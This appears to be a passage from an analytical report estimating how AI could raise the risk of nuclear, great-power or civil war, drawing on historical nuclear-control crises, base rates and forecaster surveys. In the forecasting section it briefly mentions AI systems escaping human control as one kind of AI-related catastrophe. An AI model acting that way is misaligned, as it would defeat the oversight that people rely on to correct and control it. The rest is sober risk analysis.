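A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, lorry-mounted missiles, bombers in the air and weapons in deep bunkers, all at about the same time. Even a very good attack would probably miss some of them. The table shows the chance that at least one weapon survives, assuming the attacker's success against each weapon is independent of its success against the others.

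| Chance of destroying each weapon | Rival has 50 weapons | Rival has 600 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 39% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 45% |

China has about 600 warheads, so even an attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each one would have nearly an even chance of losing a city. The attacker also couldn't know its real odds, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal, and a simulation may rest on wrong assumptions. The defender can make an attack harder by using decoys. Fearon cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be too hard for any computer. If AI made it possible to track submarines at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

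The assumption of independence matters because a cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders might stop every weapon at once. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Nuclear powers can also isolate their launch networks more thoroughly and use printed tables of random codes. But orders to submarines and mobile launchers must travel by radio or a similar signal, so complete isolation isn't possible.

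A perfect defence seems even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably or arrive among decoys. A state could also attack without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into a rival's cities or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Ukraine has smuggled attack drones deep into Russia and used them against airfields. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear weapon over very long distances.

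Fearon argues convincingly that AGI wouldn't free a state from the threat of retaliation for long. The argument is less convincing for the first months after a breakthrough, because many of the countermeasures take years to build. Some are also dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could fall into someone else's hands, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to deter.

### Fear of losing the deterrent

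Brundage's warning about leaders who think a rival is about to disarm them applies even if the leaders are wrong. Americans in the 1950s believed first in a "bomber gap" and then in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and neither existed. Spies could at least try to count bombers and missiles, which they can't do with AI capabilities.

Even a small improvement in first-strike capability can make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose state B would lose 100 if state A struck first, but only 60 if B struck first and destroyed some of A's weapons. B does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that A is about to attack is above 60%. If better targeting reduces B's loss from striking first to 30, a chance above 30% is enough. A can reason the same way, and B's fear gives A more reason to expect an attack. If striking first didn't reduce either side's losses, fear of an attack would not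 be a reason to start one. Fearon thinks this mutual fear is a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned first strike.

A state might also act well before it lost its deterrent. If state B expects that state A could disarm it in two years, B's nuclear threats will work now but not later. B could demand that A stop an AI project or admit inspectors, and back the demand by putting its nuclear forces on alert. It might then explode a weapon over empty ocean to show that it was serious. B wouldn't want a nuclear war, but its threats would work only by making one more likely. Proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage face a similar problem if a rival ignores the first attacks.

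Using a nuclear weapon against A would be much harder to justify, because A could still retaliate. B would be accepting probable destruction now to avoid domination later, and most governments would presumably rather live with a stronger rival. A dictator might choose differently if he expected A to use its new power to overthrow him.

In the past, states that feared inferiority have usually built more weapons or taken risks short of using them. In 1962, the United States had far more missiles that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States. Nikita Khrushchev placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to narrow this gap. This led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, but neither side used a nuclear weapon.

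Leaders may have less time to think in a future crisis. According to AI Frontiers, gliding hypersonic missiles, which can steer around radars, will probably cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. This is most plausible for countries without satellites that can detect a launch. Leaders are unlikely to respond by handing the launch decision to AI, since they guard that power closely and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep it.

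*"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. It concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". This is good evidence against the view that only luck has prevented nuclear war. It is weaker evidence about how leaders would behave if they thought they were about to lose their deterrent permanently, because few if any have been in that position.

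### Keeping control of the weapons

*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects case studies of political turmoil in countries with nuclear weapons or nuclear programmes. Sokolski and Tertrais count nine states that have built nuclear weapons and find that four (France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan) went through severe crises that affected the security or control of their weapons. As far as anyone knows, no rebels or terrorists got hold of a usable weapon in any of these cases.

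Protecting nuclear weapons from a foreign attack can make them harder to control at home. A government that fears a first strike will want to spread its weapons out, move them around and let local commanders fire them if the capital is destroyed, whereas one that fears a coup will want them in a few guarded places with the codes locked away. If AI makes nuclear powers more afraid of a first strike, they may therefore take precautions they would regret in a domestic crisis.

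### A French bomb in the Sahara

In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Scientists at Reggan, far to the south, were preparing France's fourth nuclear test, and de Gaulle ordered them to bring it forward. Maurice Challe, one of the rebel generals, telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test, and reportedly asked him to keep the bomb because "it will always be useful".

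Thiry hesitated. Some of the troops at the base sympathised with the rebels, so the base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. The scientists sent out an empty convoy under heavy guard, while an engineer drove the bomb's core to the test tower in his own Citroën 2CV. They set off the bomb on the morning of 25 April, a few hours after the coup had collapsed. It produced roughly a kiloton, far less than planned, partly because they had hurried.

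Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on France, thinks de Gaulle had the bomb destroyed mainly to show that he was still in charge, rather than to keep it from the rebels, as later writers often said. Thiry and the scientists did worry about its security, however. The rebels never made the bomb a main objective, and their troops were busy in the northern cities. They also couldn't have used it easily, because it was a test device that depended on equipment in the tower. Its distance from the rebels and its design protected it as much as anyone's loyalty did. Armed forces can move and fire a modern warhead, so it wouldn't have the same technical protection unless it had good electronic locks.

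### China's Cultural Revolution

In 1966, Mao Zedong called on young radicals to attack supposed enemies within the Communist Party, and the staff of China's main nuclear weapons factory split into rival factions. That October, the missile forces fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of western China, and the warhead exploded on target. Nie Rongzhen, the head of the nuclear programme, later described the test as a risky assignment, which suggests that the leadership knew about it, although some people took it to be unauthorised.

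Early in 1967, a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and the military commander of Xinjiang threatened to seize the nuclear test site there unless Mao restrained the radicals. In Qinghai, home to China's nuclear weapons factory, soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper office. Premier Zhou Enlai then put the province under martial law and the factory under military control. Three months later, China tested its first hydrogen bomb.

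The warheads stayed secure in 1967 because the army kept obeying the central leaders, even while parts of it were fighting the radicals. Mark Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China, also stresses that the unit guarding the warheads was separate from the units with the missiles, so a rebellious missile commander would have had no warheads to use. China later moved its main warhead store into the mountains of Shaanxi and, as of 2013, still kept most warheads there, apart from the missiles. Stokes warns that this arrangement is more vulnerable to a disarming first strike. If AI made Chinese leaders more afraid of such a strike, they would have reason to give up the separation that protected the warheads in 1967.

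### The Soviet collapse

The most serious case began in January 1990, when nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize Soviet nuclear weapons. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the chapter on the Soviet Union, interviewed a man who said he was at an airfield near Baku as bombers prepared to fly weapons out. A crowd blocked the runway, and armed men were reportedly on their way. One bomber fired its cannon into the concrete, moving its fire closer to the crowd until people fled. A second source confirmed the outline but not the details. The Soviet government then withdrew its shorter-range nuclear weapons from most of the outlying republics, probably before the spring of 1991.

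In August 1991, officials who wanted to save the Soviet Union cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday home and took away the "nuclear suitcase", the portable console he needed to authorise a launch. He was without it for about 73 hours. Only three men had to cooperate: the head of the secret police, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. The two military men had their own consoles, and Sokov believes these gained extra powers once the system registered the president as out of contact. The coup's leaders also raised the alert level, and one airman recalled crews near Khabarovsk loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft that morning.

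Accounts disagree about what restrained the plotters. In the same book, Tertrais reports that the heads of three armed services cut them off from the nuclear command system, whereas Sokov thinks they could bypass those commanders. The plotters seem to have wanted to warn other countries not to interfere, and there is no evidence that they planned to launch anything. But a foreign government that noticed the alert could have misread it.

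When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, nuclear weapons remained in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Loyal soldiers guarded them well, but for several months it was unclear which state the soldiers should serve. In 1992, the staff of two storage sites in Ukraine swore loyalty to the new Ukrainian state, giving it physical control of some warheads but not the codes to arm them. Ukraine's own experts advised that a full nuclear programme would be too expensive, and the United States pressed the new states to give up the weapons and offered them aid. Russia had all the weapons by 1996.

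Economic collapse also led to the theft of nuclear material. In 1992, when inflation reached an estimated 2,200%, Leonid Smirnov, a worker at a nuclear plant near Moscow, began taking home 50 to 70 grams of weapons-grade uranium at a time. Each theft was small enough to pass as normal waste. After five months he had 1.5 kilograms, and the police found it only because they were arresting his friends for something else. The amount was far too little for a bomb, and he had no buyer.

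Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, counts about 20 well-documented thefts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but none of a complete weapon. He says the thefts did not happen amid political turmoil, and blames complacency about security more than crises. That is fair if turmoil means coups and riots, but one of the thieves, Smirnov, stole because inflation had made his pay nearly worthless. Of these cases, his shows the most direct link between economic upheaval and nuclear danger. It suggests that a government short of money should be especially careful to keep paying the people who handle nuclear material.

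The disorder also made a false alarm more likely. In January 1995, Norway told Russia it was about to launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the officers on duty. The launch activated Russia's emergency nuclear command system, and some officials feared for several minutes that an attack had begun.

### Pakistan

Pakistan has had repeated coups without any known loss of a weapon. In 1977, General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto and took over the nuclear programme, which had not yet produced a bomb. Zia and much of the military leadership died in a plane crash in 1988. The new president kept the programme's secret files from the prime minister and gave them to the army when he had to resign in 1993. The army seized power again in 1999, a year and a half after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, and handed it back to elected politicians in 2008.

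Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani brigadier who wrote the chapter on Pakistan, argues that these upheavals never threatened control of the weapons because nearly all Pakistani politicians agreed that the country needed them. The army's continuous role probably mattered at least as much, because the army kept the weapons when a coup changed the government. This arrangement would fail if the army split.

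Pakistan's worst known nuclear security failure came from people inside the programme. In 1976, Bhutto gave the scientist A. Q. Khan money and independence to enrich uranium quickly. Khan's network later copied three warhead designs, and at least one reached Libya. According to Bunn, insiders apparently also helped militants attack the army's headquarters and a naval base, so insiders might also help militants attack a nuclear site.

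### Which nuclear states AI could destabilise

Researchers have barely studied which of the nine nuclear-armed states AI is most likely to destabilise, so any answer relies on guesswork. The United States, Britain, France and Israel have many office workers whose jobs are exposed to AI, but they also have firm civilian control of their weapons and governments that can borrow or raise taxes. Still, good institutions don't prevent every mistake. In 2007, an American bomber carried six nuclear-armed missiles across the country because nobody had noticed that the warheads were still in them.

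Many software and call-centre workers in India have jobs exposed to AI, but the country seems to have secure civilian control. Pakistan and North Korea, which Bunn considered the most urgent cases in 2013, have fewer jobs that language models could replace. AI might hurt Pakistan indirectly by reducing the money its citizens send home from abroad, but nobody has shown that the loss would be large enough to divide its army. North Korea's closed economy gives it some protection from job losses, and its government could use AI to watch people more closely.

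Russia and China are harder to judge. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a nuclear console, and experts disagree about whether the military could order a launch without the president. A struggle for power in Moscow could therefore be dangerous whatever its cause. China is adopting AI quickly and already has many workers whom robots could replace. But the Communist Party controls the army closely, and outsiders know little about how Chinese commanders would behave if the country's leaders were divided.

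Past crises in France, China and the Soviet Union are a poor guide to the upheaval AI might cause in nuclear-armed states. The Algerian War, the Cultural Revolution and the Soviet collapse all involved disputes over who should rule, and unemployment alone didn't cause any of them.

Outside help might also be harder to arrange than it was in the 1990s. Sokov points out that the United States was then powerful enough to press the former Soviet republics to give up their weapons and rich enough to help pay for it. In another collapse, several powers might back rival factions, each hoping its faction would end up with the arsenal. If AI had also caused turmoil in the United States, its government might have little money or attention to spare.

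## Estimating the added risk

Any of these routes could be real and still add very little to the chance of war. How much it adds depends on how likely a war was anyway, how far an AI shock would raise that likelihood, and how likely the shock is. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of war without the shock, *P*<sub>1</sub> is the chance with it, and *q* is the chance that the shock happens, the added risk is

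*q* × (*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>).

History gives a reasonable idea of *P*<sub>0</sub> for civil war and a poor one for war between great powers. The other two numbers are mostly guesses.

### How often civil wars start

Between 1980 and 2007, the yearly chance of a civil war starting was 2.1% in the 118 low- and middle-income countries that Ciccone studied and 2.6% in sub-Saharan Africa.

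Civil war is much more likely in poor countries than in rich ones. Using data from 1945 to 1999, Fearon and Laitin (2002), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, estimated that a country typical in other ways had an 18% chance of a civil war over a decade if it was at the 10th percentile of income, 11% at the median, and 1% at the 90th percentile. Spread evenly over the ten years, that is about 2%, 1.2% and 0.1% a year. Their definition is looser than Ciccone's, because it counts a conflict that kills 1,000 people over its whole course. It can therefore include Northern Ireland's Troubles, which killed about 3,500 people but never 1,000 in one year.

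The type of government seems to matter too. Brookings (2017) reviews research showing that established democracies and harsh autocracies have few civil wars, while states that mix the two have the most. This pattern may be partly circular, because the usual index of government type places some countries in the middle partly because they already have political violence, as the political scientist James Vreeland pointed out in 2008. Democracy also protects poor countries less well than rich ones.

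Rich democracies therefore have a far lower base rate than any of these averages. Leaving aside colonial wars and Israel's fighting with Palestinian groups, they have had almost no civil wars since 1945. Suppose 25 such countries went 80 years without one, or 2,000 country-years. If the true risk were 0.15% per country per year, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing no civil wars in that time, so the record is too short to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01% or lower.

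### A worked example

A country with a 1% chance of civil war each year has about a 9.6% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). If an AI shock raises the yearly chance by 30%, to 1.3%, the ten-year chance rises to about 12.3% (1 − 0.987<sup>10</sup>), an increase of 2.7 percentage points. If the shock itself has a one-in-four chance of happening, the added risk is about 0.7 points.

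| Yearly chance of civil war | Over ten years | Over ten years with the shock | Added risk if the shock has a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (average poor or middle-income country) | 19.1% | 24.2% | 1.3 points |
| 1% | 9.6% | 12.3% | 0.7 points |
| 0.1% (rich democracy) | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.07 points |

These figures assume that the shock begins at once and lasts all ten years. If it began halfway through, it would add about 1.4 percentage points in the middle row instead of 2.7. But many countries could suffer the same shock together. If it hit fifty countries like the one in the middle row for the whole decade, they would have between one and two extra civil wars on average.

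The 30% is Ciccone's estimate for a change of roughly 20% in farm prices, and applying it to AI is an assumption. Nobody knows how far the labour share would have to fall to be as dangerous as a 20% fall in farm prices. A fall in crop prices also hurts different workers from the ones AI has affected so far, and it makes a country poorer, whereas AI should make it richer.

The estimate is imprecise even for farm prices. Its margin of error runs from about 3% to 57%, which would put the ten-year figure in the example between 9.8% and 14.6%.

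The table assumes that a shock raises the risk by the same proportion in every country. In Ciccone's data, the 30% effect amounted to 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year. If a shock instead added 0.6 points everywhere, a rich democracy's yearly chance would rise from 0.1% to 0.7%, and its ten-year chance would be 6.8% instead of 1.3%. The proportional assumption is more believable, because the courts, police and elections that keep the risk low would mostly survive the shock. But Ciccone's data include no rich countries, so they can't confirm this.

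A survey can give a misleading value for *q*, the chance of the shock, if its question doesn't ask for a probability. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published a figure of 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked its regular panel of AI experts what share of the panel would later say that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to misjudge it. The institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out.

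Survey results also differ on timing. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, if it does so this century. In *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), 58% of the 447 strategists and foresight specialists surveyed expected AGI by 2036. Neither survey estimates the chance of an economic shock, which also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how governments respond.

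### What growth could offset

AI could also lower the risk of civil war by making countries richer. In Fearon and Laitin's estimates, an extra $1,000 of income per person, in 1985 prices, is associated with about 29% lower odds of a civil war starting. Suppose income in the middle row's country grows from $2,000 per person to $3,000. Its yearly chance of civil war falls from 1% to about 0.71%, and the 30% shock then raises it to 0.92%, still slightly below where it began. But at 4% growth a year, that rise in income takes about ten years, while the shock could arrive in two.

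The link between income and peace may not be causal. Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol argued in 2010 that it disappears after accounting for historical conditions that shaped both income and conflict. The evidence about sudden changes is better. In 2004, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to predict economic growth in 41 African countries and found that a five-percentage-point drop in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by half. However, they counted conflicts much smaller than civil wars, and other researchers, including Ciccone, have disputed the result. Their data also come from places where economic downturns usually hurt farm workers.

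AI could lower wages while the economy grows, so its effect on the risk of civil war depends on why richer countries have fewer civil wars. Fearon and Laitin think income mainly reflects the strength of the state, meaning its police, roads and knowledge of remote areas. If so, growth that goes to the owners of capital could still protect a country, as long as the government taxes it and spends the money well. If income matters because well-paid people don't join rebellions, such growth would do little to prevent war. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, it would increase conflict, because labour's share of income would fall.

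Oil exporters offer a rough test, since much of their income never passes through wages. Fearon and Laitin found that countries that relied heavily on fuel exports had more than twice the odds of civil war as other countries with the same income. That suggests discounting the benefit of growth heavily when the gains go mainly to capital. Some of the benefit should still count, because some oil states have stayed peaceful by spending on their citizens, and AI wealth is harder for rebels to seize than oil.

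### How often great powers fight

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, according to 80,000 Hours. That suggests a chance of about 2% a year. On this simple model, there was only about a 20% chance of getting from 1945 to the 2020s without another such war. Treating that period as free of great-power war also means leaving out the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other.

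Some researchers, notably the psychologist Steven Pinker, think major war has become rarer for reasons including nuclear deterrence, trade, democracy and international institutions. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he tested every definition of a decline in war and found no long-term decline under any of them. He also found that small wars are as likely as ever to become very large. He estimated that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance of a war in the next hundred years whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population.

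Eighty years without a great-power war should shift opinion somewhat, but it is too little evidence to settle which of these views is right. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is still 2% or that it fell to 0.5% after 1945. The chance of 80 peaceful years is about 20% at the higher rate and 67% at the lower one, so this person should now consider the lower rate 77% likely (0.67 ÷ 0.87). The chance of a great-power war over the next 25 years is 40% at the higher rate and 12% at the lower one, or about 18% after weighting by how likely each rate is. For someone who was initially 80% sure that the risk hadn't changed, the same calculation gives a 27% chance of war.

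Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, had earlier adjusted the historical rate in a similar way and got 45% by 2100, or a little under 0.8% a year. In the profile, Clare put the chance before 2050 at about one in three and treated anything from 10% to 50% over the coming decades as reasonable. The one-in-three estimate is well above what the earlier calculation implies for the same period, and is a judgement that also reflects recent tension between the great powers.

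Researchers have tried to measure how much trade promotes peace. Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts the risk of a fatal dispute between two countries by 32%. The true effect may be smaller, since countries that trade a lot also tend to be rich and democratic, and trade was at a record high just before the First World War. If AI let countries make at home what they now import, some of this protection could disappear.

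Estimating the risk AI adds also requires knowing how much it raises the yearly risk, and for great-power war there isn't even a farm-price study to use as a rough guide. Any multiplier, including the doubling used here, is therefore invented. If AI doubled a yearly risk of 0.8%, the ten-year risk would rise from 7.7% to 14.9%. With a one-in-four chance of such a shock, that adds 1.8 percentage points.

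### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can account for things that historical averages miss, such as current relations between Washington and Beijing. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of nuclear specialists. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

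Participants also estimated how particular events would change the risk. The median participant said fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it, but more detectable missile submarines would not change it. This is mildly reassuring, because tracking submarines is one of the main ways AI could threaten second-strike capability. The median expert also thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear states would cut the risk by a quarter, enough to offset a 30% increase (1.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.98). But the experts gave the network only a 15% chance of being built.

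The Forecasting Research Institute put longer-range questions to 169 forecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public can make forecasts, the forecast for *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* was 22% in September 2026, compared with 20% in March 2023.

| Forecaster and date | Question | Answer | Depends on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
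| Stephen Clare, 80,000 Hours, 2023 | War between great powers before 2050 | About 33% | No |
| Metaculus, 2026, about 3,300 forecasters | World war before 2050 with over 10 million deaths | 22% | No |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024, 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | No |
| The same survey, 41 superforecasters | The same question | 1% | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022, 12 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons cut the world's population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | No |
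| The same tournament, 88 superforecasters | The same question | 1.8% | No |

The "no" in the last column means only that the question did not mention AI. Forecasters may already have allowed for AI, and Metaculus users list the approach of AGI among the things that make a world war more likely. Adding a separate AI risk to these figures could therefore count that risk twice.

Aylward and colleagues' survey, run for the Atlantic Council in November and December 2025, produced more alarming numbers. More than 40% of respondents expected a world war within ten years, 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon, and 36% expected Russia to break up through revolution, civil war or political disintegration. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of a world war rose from 45% to 55%, the share expecting one should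 jump from zero to 100%.

### Forecasts that depend on AI

Very few forecasts give separate estimates for worlds with and without fast AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does, using answers its panel gave in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

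That fivefold rise includes AI-related catastrophes such as engineered diseases and AI systems that escape human control. The published results don't separate these from wars that follow economic upheaval, so the figure doesn't measure the risk of war. The panel's forecast of democratic collapse is more relevant to unrest. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. But a country can become authoritarian without any fighting, and some of those who expected this were thinking more of surveillance and censorship than of job losses.

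In Aylward and colleagues' survey, 14% of respondents named economic disruption from technologies such as AI as the biggest threat to global prosperity over the next decade, up from 6% a year earlier. The question was about prosperity, so the answers do not show how many respondents expect violence.

The forecast on Metaculus for *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* was 10% in October 2024, with 36 forecasters, and 8% a year later, with 60. The question is conditional on AGI arriving, but not on it arriving quickly. As worded, it also seems to include a world war that breaks out before AGI.

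These forecasters don't appear to think AGI would add much to the danger. Their 22% forecast for 2050 works out at about 1% a year. If AGI arrived in 2031, the 8% would cover the eleven years from 2025 to 2036, or slightly less than 1% a year. But the group is tiny, and the comparison depends on when each person expects AGI.

### How good the forecasters are

Forecasts of rare events are hard to check. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and the median answer was 20%. No attack occurred, but there was an 80% chance of that even if the median estimate was right.

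Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than other forecasters at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. Expertise may therefore be of little help in predicting the break-up of a state, which is closer to what AI might cause.

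By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on these, so there is no clear reason to prefer the experts' 3.4% to the superforecasters' 1.8%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. If they also underestimated AI's effect on the economy or the military balance, their long-range forecasts of war could be too low.

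### Multiplying guesses

Estimating the risk of the worst outcomes takes more steps. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) describes how Clare estimated a chance of just under 1% that a war this century causes human extinction. Clare first assumed that wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths would keep breaking out about once every two years, or about fifty times in a century. Under Braumoeller's model, each such war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, which makes the total risk about 1.5%. But this extrapolates the model to a war more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War, and Clare thinks the result is too high. The 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%.

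The chain from AI to upheaval, failed institutions, war and catastrophe would be even longer, and small errors in the steps compound. If someone overestimates the probability of each of five steps by 50%, the product is more than seven times too high. Underestimating each step has the opposite effect. A short chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome, which makes the total too low.

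A risk estimate can be far too low if it ignores a cause that several events share. Suppose AI progress has a 20% chance of being fast, and that three things must then go wrong: mass displacement, a failed government response and organised violence. Each has a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, which makes 14% overall. Multiplying the three 14% chances together gives about 0.3%, but the true figure is about 2.5%, nine times higher, because the three failures tend to happen together when progress is fast.

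Adding up the risks from several routes to war can overstate the total when the routes share a cause. If displaced workers, weak governments and shifts in national power each seem to add 5 percentage points to the risk of war, the sum is 15, but the total could be closer to 5 if the same crisis lies behind all three. One risk can also reduce another. Unrest that slows AI adoption in the leading country makes a preventive war by its rival less likely, so adding or multiplying the two risks as if they were unrelated would overstate the danger.

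A shorter method is to ask people how much one event would change their forecast. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' study saw a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If the overall forecast is 5%, the risk is 10% with an invasion and about 3.3% without one (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 3.3% ≈ 5%), so the possibility of an invasion accounts for about a third of the total. Researchers could ask the same experts about a fast AI transition. The answer would still be a guess, but a single guess could reflect the connections between the steps.
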